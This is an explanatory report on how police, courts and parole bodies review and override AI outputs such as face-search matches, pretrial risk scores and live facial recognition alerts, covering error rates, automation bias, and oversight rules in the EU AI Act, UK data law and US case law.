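# Human review of AI outputs in policing and courts: who may overturn them and what expertise that takes

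## What police and courts get from an AI system, and where a person can overturn it

Police forces, courts and probation services use artificial intelligence (AI) to search photographs for a suspect, estimate how likely an accused person is to reoffend, watch streets for people officers are looking for, and draft reports. Most of these systems leave the last step to a person. An officer looks at the match before making an arrest, or a judge reads the risk score before setting bail. Agencies rely on this reviewer to catch the system's mistakes. How well the reviewer can do so depends a good deal on the system's output.

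### Four kinds of output

In a face search, software compares a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop camera, with stored police photographs and returns a candidate list of the people on file who look most like that person. Police in New South Wales used such a tool to compare CCTV images with mugshots until they switched off its face recognition after concerns about accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec’s facial recognition*. A candidate list can look more informative than it is, because software that doesn't apply a minimum similarity returns the nearest faces on file even when the police hold no photograph of the person.

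A risk score is a prediction about one named person. Judges in dozens of American jurisdictions receive the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. "AI" is a loose term for such tools. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most risk tools now in use appear to rest on older statistical formulas. They could identify only one working system that used more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

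An alert comes in real time and calls for a quick response. During a trial in 2026, police in Western Australia parked marked vans with cameras in public places, and software compared each passing face with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts the list at around 4,000 people. Gunshot sensors also produce alerts. Microphones pick up a bang, software classifies it, and officers receive a location. An opinion piece, Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, points out that a live camera may help police find someone whose identity they already know, while a search of stored photographs may be how a person is first named in a case. An officer with a live alert has to decide whether the passer-by is the person on the watchlist. A detective with a list of candidates from a photo search has a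 harder job, because even a striking resemblance doesn't show whether anything else connects the named person to the crime.

Drafted text is the newest kind of output. Axon's Draft One, for example, produces a police report from an officer's body camera audio, and the officer corrects and signs it. Any sentence in the draft can be wrong, and the draft can also leave something out, so the officer has no single answer to accept or reject.

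### How a score becomes a recommendation

To turn a score into a recommendation, such as "release" or "detain", someone has to decide which scores lead to which treatment. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) sets out the whole calculation as Dane County, Wisconsin, used it with the PSA.

A hypothetical 23-year-old man arrested for shoplifting has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and one missed court date in the past two years. For the score that covers missing court, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2, and the published conversion table turns these 4 points into a score of 4. For the score that covers a new arrest, the same facts add 3, 1 and 1 points, and the total of 5 also converts to a score of 4. Dane County's rule for ordinary cases recommended a signature bond (release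 on a signed promise, with no money up front) if both scores were below 5, and cash bail otherwise, so the recommendation for him would be a signature bond. If he were 22, the tool would add 2 points for his age, which would raise his new-arrest score to 5 and change the recommendation to cash bail.

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that courts, public defenders and prosecutors in each place decide together what to recommend for each pair of scores, and their choices reflect local policy, law and budgets. The recommendations differ widely. For a person who scores 5 on both scales, Dane County's rule recommended cash bail. An undated California table, the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, recommends release with phone check-ins. The City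 of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, also undated, puts the same pair of scores in its top risk level and recommends a detention hearing.

A reviewer may therefore disagree with a recommendation for quite different reasons. One is that they doubt the prediction, perhaps because the pending charge belongs to someone else with the same name, or because the person missed a court date while in hospital.

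Another point where a person can overturn the system is the cut-off for release. The Calaveras table puts the chance of staying free of arrest at 55% for people who score 5, but that number doesn't determine whether 55% is too low for release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of cut-off a normative matter that data cannot settle. A single judge usually has no power to rewrite the county's table, but can decline to treat a man of 22 very differently from a man of 23.

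A person can dispute the recommended action even when the score and the cut-off are sound. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes but does not show whether intervening would help. Some defendants would stay out of trouble, and others would be rearrested, with or without cash bail. Cash bail might also prevent a crime by one defendant and make another more likely to offend. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for jurisdictions that adopt the PSA, leaves up-front money conditions out of its model tables, partly because adequate studies do not show that they improve court appearance or public safety. A judge who had read that guide could accept every number in the Dane County calculation and still refuse to set cash bail.

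An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. It is harsh if it is stricter than the recommendation, as cash bail would be for the 23-year-old man, and lenient if it is milder, as a signature bond would be for the 22-year-old man.

Live cameras also have a cut-off, which is the level of similarity at which the software raises an alert. Rob Watts, president of the vendor Corsight AI, said in Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* that a shopping mall wants alerts only at a very high level of certainty, while police pursuing an armed murderer would look at far weaker matches. The officer who receives the alert has normally had no part in setting the cut-off.

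### When the review happens, and what it is independent of

The earliest chance to stop an error comes before anyone acts. In Western Australia, officers looked at the two images, the similarity score and conditions at the scene before deciding whether to approach the person. Under the force's rules, an alert alone was not grounds for arrest. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, treats review during live operation as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

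"Independent" at this point can mean independent of the machine's answer or of the investigating team. In a blind review, the reviewer gives a judgment before seeing the machine's answer. The officer beside the van cannot do this, because the alert itself supplies the suggested match. An examiner with a candidate list and enough time can do it by writing down the features of the unknown face before opening the list. The review is independent of the investigating team if the examiner does not know which candidate the detectives favour.

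A second look provides no new evidence under either arrangement. Eurasia Review points out that a person who studies the same photographs as the software adds no independent ground for suspicion. Neither does a witness who picks the lookalike out of a lineup, because the software determined whose face the witness saw. The case needs corroboration, meaning evidence linking the person to the offence that investigators obtained without the help of the output.

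At the point of decision, the person or body able to override the system is usually a judge or a parole board, who have legal authority to depart from its recommendation. A judge's office is independent of the police, but the judge's information may not be. In the four Utah counties where Imai and colleagues ran a trial of the PSA, judges made the first bail decision from files, without a hearing or any word from the defendant or a lawyer. The file held the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two that almost always came from the arresting officer, any criminal history search the judge chose to run, and in some cases the PSA. A judge in this position can reject the score but has little except the officer's account to weigh against it. A judge who reads the score first is also not independent of the system's answer. A court could preserve that independence by asking for a provisional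 decision before it releases the score.

Reconsideration after a complaint or an appeal comes last. The reviewer has more time by then and often more facts, but the stop or the night in jail has already happened. At this stage, the reviewer's independence from the agency that used the system matters most. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) placed complaints within the force's own accountability processes but also promised independent audits. The force has described the evaluation after the trial as internal. The state's information commissioner had no part in the design and said that the police had not invited it to any formal consultation (OIC WA, 2026).

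### Errors, biases and the outcomes nobody sees

A false positive is a wrong match or a wrong prediction of harm, as when a camera flags a stranger or a court jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A false negative is a miss, as when a wanted man walks past the camera undetected or a defendant with a low score commits a robbery. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If Dane County had set its cut-off one step higher, the 22-year-old man would have received a signature bond, and so would everyone else with his scores, including those who went on to offend.

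Automation bias means following an output when other available information shows it to be wrong. An officer shows it by arresting a man from a candidate list despite a time sheet that puts him at work during the crime. The EDPS cites Durham Constabulary in England as a classic case. Officers there often followed a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. But frequent agreement is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Experimenters therefore plant outputs they know to be wrong.

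Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a reviewer disregards an output that is more accurate than the reviewer's own judgment. A parole officer who once saw a low-scoring man commit a serious crime might ignore low scores from then on, and predict less accurately as a result. But an override does not prove aversion, because a judge may notice something that the formula does not include. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo.

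In selective adherence, a reviewer follows the output when it matches what they already believed and disregards it otherwise. A judge who thinks young men from one neighbourhood are dangerous may cite a high score for one of them and dismiss a low score for another. A count of how often that judge followed or rejected the tool over a year could make this look like healthy scepticism.

A reviewer's errors are hard to count because of the selective labels problem, which is that outcomes can be observed only under the decision actually made. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have offended if released. The problem is milder with money bail, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) notes that the outcome on a signature bond is still unknown for everyone given cash bail.

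In Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts from Dane County, new violent criminal activity followed in 80 of 1,410 cases with a signature bond and 29 of 481 cases with cash bail, about 6% in each group. These counts don't establish whether cash bail reduced violence. It may have had no effect, or judges may have imposed it on riskier people and it lowered their rate to the average. Visible outcomes also distort how the public sees reviewers, because a lenient override that goes wrong produces a victim and a news report, while an unnecessary detention leaves no visible error.

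### Wrong alerts in Western Australia

The same number of errors can look negligible or substantial depending on what it is divided by. Western Australia's trial ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026. The three-month counts below are police figures from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, and the final counts are from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page. The last row is calculated from these counts by division.

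| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect, as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Incorrect, as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The force published the share of faces that led to a mistaken alert and offered it as a sign of high accuracy. For a member of the public, that share is a fair guide to the chance of being wrongly flagged when walking past the van. But the reviewer sees only the 292 alerts, not the 1.38 million faces. About one alert in 32 was wrong, or roughly one for every eleven deployments of the van. An officer who approved every alert without looking would have been right 97% of the time but would have missed every wrong alert.

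The share of alerts that are false also depends on who is in the crowd. Suppose the same cameras scanned another 1.38 million people, none of them on the watchlist. At the same rate of error per face, there would again be about nine alerts, all of them false. A force that moves its vans to a place where fewer people on the watchlist pass should expect a higher proportion of false alerts, even if the software stays the same.

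None of the nine mistakes led to an arrest. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said each one resulted in a conversation with the person concerned, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). Unless the force left out of its count any alerts that officers dismissed on sight, comparing the images on screen prevented none of the nine stops, and only the conversation in the street cleared each person.

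Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, rejected the force's denominator and proposed using the 122 arrests instead. He argued that if half of those people escaped conviction, the error rate would be 50%. That rate would not measure only mistaken identifications, because convictions depend on the whole case and a court may acquit someone the camera identified correctly. But he is right that a count of mistaken identities doesn't show whether the arrests were justified.

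The published counts don't include false negatives, meaning people on the watchlist who walked past the cameras without setting off an alert. They appear only in the total number of faces scanned. The force would need a separate test to estimate how many there were, such as adding volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and having the volunteers walk past the cameras.

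## What the law requires of the human reviewer

In Western Australia, the police force itself wrote the rule that an alert alone was not grounds for arrest. Legislatures and courts in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have put some rules of this kind into law. EU law regulates both the AI system and the decision that follows from it, while UK law on police data mainly regulates the decision. American courts have mostly relied on the judge's freedom to disagree with a score and the defendant's right to challenge it.

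### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act splits the work of oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A police force that buys a face search tool is a deployer.

An agency can't avoid these rules by leaving the last step to an officer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) cites draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". If human involvement exempted a system, most of the tools that police and courts use would fall outside the rules.

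The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives examples. A score that estimates whether a detained young person will reoffend is high-risk even though officials weigh it alongside other information and make the final decision. Scores that support parole decisions or that criminal courts use to predict reoffending are also high-risk. A program that gathers old convictions and probation reports into a case file is exempt because it only prepares for a human assessment.

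The Commission leaves gunshot detectors out of the high-risk class because they respond to sounds and not people. The Act's oversight rules therefore don't apply to them, even when police send armed officers to a street in response to an alert. The Commission also leaves out maps that predict burglaries by neighbourhood and software that enhances images for human experts to examine. A detective might use such software to sharpen a blurred still and then run a face search on the result. On the Commission's reading, the oversight rules would cover the search but not the sharpening, even if the sharpening had altered the face.

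These examples appear to come from the draft guidelines, so they may change. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft covers only which systems are high-risk and that guidance on how to comply will follow.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act describes the oversight that a high-risk system must allow. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which takes in the amendments of July 2026, lists five things that the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to do:

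- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. An officer beside a camera van would need to know in what light or at what angle its matches become unreliable.
- Remain aware of a possible tendency towards automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A judge who took a 4 on a six-point scale to mean a four-in-six chance of reoffending would be misreading it.
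- Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The duty behind this list falls on the provider, which must supply a system that enables people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider might meet this duty with a clear manual, a warning about over-reliance and a button for rejecting a match, even if the reviewer approves every match. The item on automation bias is limited in the same way, since it requires awareness of the tendency but no evidence that the reviewer can resist it.

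The power to override is a stricter requirement. It has to exist "in any particular situation", so a probation service that ordered its officers to follow every recommendation would remove a power the provider had to build in. It is less clear whether a service could require a supervisor's signature for each override, because the officer could still disagree but the supervisor would decide whether the override took effect.

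### Who may act as reviewer

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", because a well-designed screen achieves little if the police force assigns an untrained clerk to use it. A reviewer may have one of these without the others. An experienced face examiner may be competent but lack authority if only the lead detective can drop a suspect, and a judge with ample authority may never have been trained in what a risk score means.

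The European Commission's *Article 26* text does not define these words. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has identified. A police force could reasonably conclude that a half-day course is enough for an officer who receives live alerts but far too little for an examiner who works from blurred stills. It would have to defend both conclusions without a legal minimum to cite.

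The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened a related duty in Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI to a sufficient level. They must now take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Article 4 would therefore be little help to a defendant who complained that a particular officer did not understand the software. The amendment did not change Article 26(2), however, so the person who oversees a high-risk system must still be competent to do so.

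The Act also requires some records of the review. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 12 requires the logs to show who verified the results. It does not require the verifier's reasons, so an agency that wants to know why an examiner accepted a match will have to ask for them separately.

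### Two people for a biometric identification

Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification from a remote biometric identification system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. These systems include live cameras and searches of stored photographs. The rule does not cover systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, according to *Annex I*, a copy of the Act's list of high-risk uses from the civil liberties group Statewatch. For example, a custody sergeant who checks a detainee's face against the photograph filed under the name the detainee gave would not need a colleague to confirm the result.

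If one of the two people declines to confirm the match, the force is not allowed to act on the identification. The article doesn't specify whether a detective may then ask a third colleague, or define "separately". Two officers could look at the same candidate list at different times, with the second knowing what the first had decided, and the force might claim that each had verified the match separately. A stricter force would use blind review. The requirement assumes that a second checker adds much to the first, which is an empirical question under either arrangement.

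The agencies most likely to need this rule can also be exempt from it. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception requires a law, so a police chief cannot invoke it just because a second examiner is too expensive. A suspect in one EU country might therefore have the protection of two reviewers while a suspect across the border has one.

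### Permission to search

The Act also requires someone outside the investigation to approve certain searches. Article 5 generally forbids police to identify people with live cameras in public places, but allows it for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. Under Article 5(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, each use also needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In urgent cases police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours.

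Article 26(10) sets a looser rule for searches of recorded images. When police search for a particular person suspected or convicted of an offence, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The authorisation may come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. Unlike Article 5(3), Article 26(10) does not describe the administrative authority as "independent". If the request is refused, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

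Police need no authorisation to use the system for the initial identification of a potential suspect, provided that they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This would normally cover a detective who compares a still from a shop robbery with stored photographs. The exception makes sense for the search itself, since police can't ask a court for permission to look for a named person before they have a name. But it also means police need no outside approval for the kind of search in which a lookalike with no other connection to the crime can become the suspect.

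Even where authorisation is compulsory, the judge approves the use of the system and not its result, because a judge who gives permission in advance cannot have seen the match. Once there is a match, Article 26(10) bars police from taking a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person "based solely on the output". It doesn't specify how much more they need or expressly require corroboration, so a detective might try to count his own opinion that the two faces look alike as the additional basis.

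### When these duties begin

Most of these duties are not yet binding. The rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the position in December 2026, using the dates in the European Parliament and Council text.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
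| Support for staff understanding of AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Authorisation of live biometric searches (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Oversight by competent people, two-person rule and authorisation of searches in recorded images (Articles 14 and 26), for new systems in policing and the courts | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' systems that were on the market or in use before that date and whose design has not changed significantly | 2 August 2030 |

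The last row could matter more than the one above it. The grace period applies to a type and model of system, so if a provider has lawfully sold one unit before 2 December 2027, later units with the same design benefit too. A police force could buy an existing model of face search software in 2028 and have until August 2030 to comply. A significant change to the design after December 2027 would end the grace period early. Software companies update their products often, so whether a system keeps its grace period will often depend on which updates count as significant.

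The amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the deployer's duties in Article 26, alongside those on the oversight requirements in Article 14. These guidelines could help define "competence".

### When a decision is "solely" automated

Until the new duties begin, data protection law is the main EU rule on what a person must contribute to these decisions. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs personal data that police, prosecutors, criminal courts and prisons use to deal with crime. Each member state applies it through its own legislation. Article 11 prohibits a decision based solely on automated processing if it has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them, unless EU or national law authorises it. That law must provide safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention from the organisation responsible for the data.

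A person can therefore enter the process before or after the decision, with different legal results. If a parole board considers a score together with the prisoner's file and reaches its own view, the decision is not solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. If software alone refuses parole under a law that permits it, the prisoner can ask for someone to step in afterwards. This gives agencies a reason to involve a person before the decision. An agency could have someone approve whatever appears on the screen and claim that Article 11 no longer applies.

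The Article 29 Working Party (2018), then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, anticipated this tactic in *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, which interprets a similar prohibition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The guidelines require oversight that is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A clerk who routinely applied the system's result without any real influence over it would not meet this standard. The guidelines don't bind courts and were written for the GDPR, not for the police, but they give an agency a practical reason to show its reviewers the whole file instead of only the system's score.

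The EU Court of Justice described the review itself in more detail in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the law under which authorities screen airline passengers. Software compares each passenger's booking data with police databases and criteria the authorities have set in advance. EU legislation on passenger data already required a person to review every match individually before passing it on for action.

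The Court held that member states must give reviewers clear and precise guidance, and that the screening unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also check that the automated result is not discriminatory. The unit must document the review, and if the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The Court also ruled out machine learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human review, partly because it might then be impossible to explain why a passenger had matched.

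According to the judgment, individual review in 2018 and 2019 found that the match was wrong for at least five of every six people the software had identified. A reviewer who approved everything would have been wrong at least 83% of the time, compared with about 3% on the Western Australian alerts. The same legal duty to review each match can therefore involve very different work, depending on how often the system is right. The ruling concerns passenger data, so it does not directly require a police force to write criteria for reviewing face matches. But a force without such criteria would find it difficult to justify checking suspects' matches less carefully than those of airline passengers.

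In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which declined to tell her how it had weighted the factors in her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. Had the Court accepted this, the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency could deny having decided anything.

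Risk scoring in criminal cases can divide the work in the same way. If a probation service calculated a score and a parole board nearly always followed it, a prisoner could argue that the decision was made when the software produced the score. The argument is plausible because the Directive and the GDPR both refer to decisions based solely on automated processing. But the ruling interprets the GDPR, and a court would have to decide whether to extend it to the Directive. The Court also set no numerical threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. In the case before it, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. After *SCHUFA*, a high rate of agreement between the reviewer and the tool may carry legal weight even if the tool is usually right.

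### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act's provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and include separate rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies.

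Under this definition, a clerk who approves everything no longer counts as a human reviewer, at least on paper. But the Act also widened what police may do without a reviewer. The earlier law allowed solely automated decisions with serious adverse effects only if some other law required or authorised them. Police may now make such decisions more generally if they tell the person about the decision and let the person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. A decision based on a face match alone would need explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises it.

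Police can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may not know about this review, in which case the reviewer has to find out without his help that, for example, his time sheet shows he was at work or the camera footage shows his brother.

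Whether human involvement is "meaningful" remains largely a matter of judgment. *Guidance on AI and data protection*, which the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued before the 2025 Act, says reviewers should not apply recommendations routinely. It says they should have the authority and competence to go against the system, and should weigh its recommendation alongside all the available input data and other relevant factors. The Act also lets ministers make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. They could set a demanding standard or accept a fairly limited check.

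### American courts and the judge's discretion

American courts have accepted risk scores because a judge remains free to disagree with them. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court reviewed a sentence imposed by a judge who had seen the results of two questionnaires, one on the risk of reoffending and the other on substance abuse. The court allowed judges to use such results to supplement other evidence, for example when deciding whether to suspend a sentence or what treatment to order. It did not allow them to treat a score as an aggravating circumstance or use it to set the length of a sentence.

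The Wisconsin Supreme Court added conditions in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The trial judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing high scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret, and that a prediction based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court rejected the appeal, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the tool, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

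Under *Loomis*, a judge may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge who uses the score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The report that presents the score must include written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

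These warnings are the closest the decision comes to training the reviewer. The court did not require judges to learn how the tool works or to show that they can interpret it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The duty to give independent reasons also has a weakness, because a judge can read a high score first and then find support for it in the defendant's record, and the written reasons would look the same as those of a judge who had not been influenced. Only studies of judges' decisions can show whether they use their discretion as these courts assume.

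Virginia wrote the principle into law in 2025. Its statute requires the judge or other responsible official to make all decisions on pretrial release, prosecution, verdicts, sentencing, probation, parole and the supervision of offenders. No such decision may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker", and a defendant may raise any objection the law allows to an AI tool's recommendation or prediction. The statute doesn't require the involvement to be meaningful, so a judge who glanced at a recommendation and signed it might satisfy the wording. The list also omits investigations and arrests, so it doesn't cover many face searches.

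A New Jersey appeals court strengthened review by the defence in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a case that began with the robbery of a shop. A New Jersey intelligence centre searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York Police Department, whose analyst named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses later picked his photograph from a police array. The prosecution did not plan to present the match at trial, and argued that the defence therefore did not need details of the search.

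The court ordered disclosure because the search had led the police to Arteaga and so to the witness identifications. The material included the software's error rates, any edits to the photograph, the other candidates with their ranks and scores, and the analyst's training and qualifications. A defence lawyer could use it to ask whether the analyst had any training in comparing faces, or whether another candidate ranked higher than Arteaga. Courts in other states don't have to follow the decision, and a defendant may already have spent months in jail by the time the defence receives the documents.

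### What these laws leave undefined

None of these statutes, directives and rulings sets a test that a reviewer must pass. Article 26(2) of the AI Act comes closest with its demand for competence, but it names no examination, minimum accuracy or number of training hours. *Ligue des droits humains* requires criteria for the review without requiring proof that the reviewers can apply them. In *Arteaga* the defence could learn that an analyst had no qualifications, and the ruling would not for that reason alone have disqualified the analyst. An agency may choose a test of its own, and the designer of a review would also have to settle several other matters:

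- **What the reviewer sees first.** No text here requires a blind review. A judge may read the score before the file, and an examiner may open the candidate list before studying the unknown face.
- **How long the review takes.** A reviewer with thirty seconds for each match might have full authority to reject it and no realistic chance of noticing the error. Article 26 mentions "necessary support" but not workload.
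- **What reasons to record.** *Loomis* asks a sentencing judge to explain the independent grounds for a sentence. The AI Act's logs can identify who confirmed a face match without showing which features persuaded them.
- **How much agreement is too much.** *SCHUFA* treats strong reliance on a score as legally significant, and UK law asks whether involvement was meaningful. Neither gives a rate of agreement at which a reviewer stops being one.
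- **What happens to a reviewer who performs badly.** A force could discover that an examiner accepts most wrong matches, and these laws contain no set procedure for removing that person from the work or reopening the earlier cases.

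## Choosing who may overturn the output

An agency that must give its reviewers authority still has to choose them. *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), the Council on Criminal Justice's framework for American agencies, defines meaningful oversight as review by someone who has access to information, enough time, training and the authority to override the output, whose decision is recorded, and who is accountable for it. Few people in a police force or a court meet all these conditions.

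### Officers and their supervisors

The officer who receives an output can act on it fastest and often knows things the system doesn't, such as how frightened a victim seemed. But the officer also faces the consequences of disagreeing. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work in the United States, most of them staff of the agencies that calculate risk scores and send recommendations to judges. One officer would recommend against bond for anyone charged with rape, even if the tool recommended release, to avoid blame if the person raped someone after release, and preferred to "let the judge override me". Another opposed release for people charged with child sex offences because of how it would look.

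Fear can also stop an officer from overriding an output. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to reject an output because it could later turn out to be right. A release that goes wrong is far more visible than a needless detention, so when front-line staff do override, they are likely to choose harsher decisions more often than more lenient ones.

The authority to override a tool also lets officers pursue aims of their own. One of Riley's interviewees would not recommend release for a homeless person who used heroin every day, fearing a fatal overdose. The tool predicted missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses. An agency should decide whether the risk of an overdose is an acceptable reason for jailing someone before it gives officers the power to override.

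A supervisor is further from the case and usually needs minutes or hours to review it, but can compare officers and notice one who never disagrees with the tool. Supervisors answer for their unit's workload and public reputation, so they may be reluctant to approve a correct override that would add work or draw criticism. They also influence how often officers disagree with the tool. Virginia's guidelines set a 15% limit on the share of recommendations pretrial officers should override, and officers must write a short justification for each formal override. The state questioned one officer about his frequent overrides but never punished him.

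Such a cap can keep officers consistent, but it makes an officer's later overrides harder than the earlier ones, regardless of their merits. Riley found that staff worked around the cap. Some wrote to the judge about aggravating or mitigating circumstances without recording an override. When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, one officer changed the answers about work and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new answers.

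Officers can also change a score without meaning to. In one Virginia agency, one officer counted people as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague required 30. *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse* (2023), a study of police in England and Wales, likewise found that the answers on a risk form varied with the officer who completed it. Whoever fills in the form therefore has some power over the output, even if the rules let only someone else override it. A count of overrides would not include the officer who adjusted the answers. Riley suggests asking whether any such intervention leaves a record, whether the record names the officer, who can see the record, and whether the intervention breaks an explicit rule.

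### Specialist units

A face examiner or forensic psychologist knows more than a patrol officer about how AI outputs in their field go wrong. A specialist who works outside the investigating team also gains little from an arrest. A court or the head of a laboratory can hold the specialist to a professional standard. But specialist review takes longer, because there are few specialists and most don't work through the night.

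Spain divides the work between officers and specialists when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. Under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the officers who take the first steps in the investigation assess her risk before she leaves the police station, so if she goes home that night, she depends on the judgment of whichever officer was on duty. Specialist police staff handle the first follow-up, which must take place within 15 days if her risk is medium or higher. The separate *Protocolo de valoración forense urgente del riesgo de violencia de género* (2020) provides for an urgent assessment by forensic staff outside the police.

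Some agencies adopt a tool because they have no specialists. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2024) describes a Basque tool for partner violence cases that the authorities introduced to make up for a lack of human experts. An agency in that position can't send doubtful scores to its own experts, so it has to borrow some from another service or accept that nobody on its staff is qualified to overturn the scores.

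### Judges and bodies that hear complaints

A judge can reject a score without asking a superior. Appeal courts review judges' decisions, and in many American states judges also face elections, so a lenient override may carry a political risk. Judges know the law and can hear both sides, but they depend on others for the facts. They can also act only when a case reaches them, so they are suited to reviewing outputs used in bail or sentencing decisions but not camera alerts.

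An independent body that acts on complaints, such as an ombudsman or an appeal court, has no investigation to protect, but it sees only the cases that people bring, often after the harm is done. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a Spanish ruling of September 2020 against the Interior Ministry, which held the state responsible for the Civil Guard's poor protection of a woman whose husband killed her after she reported him for violence.

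Reconsideration can still prevent harm if it happens before the decision takes effect. In England and Wales, Parole Board decisions generally remain provisional for 21 days, during which the prisoner or the justice secretary can ask the Board to reconsider. The prisoner stays in custody in the meantime. The grounds are limited to irrationality, unfair procedure and legal error, so a prisoner who argues only that the panel gave too much weight to a risk score would probably fail. The Board handles the request itself, so the reviewer is independent of the prison but not of the body that made the decision.

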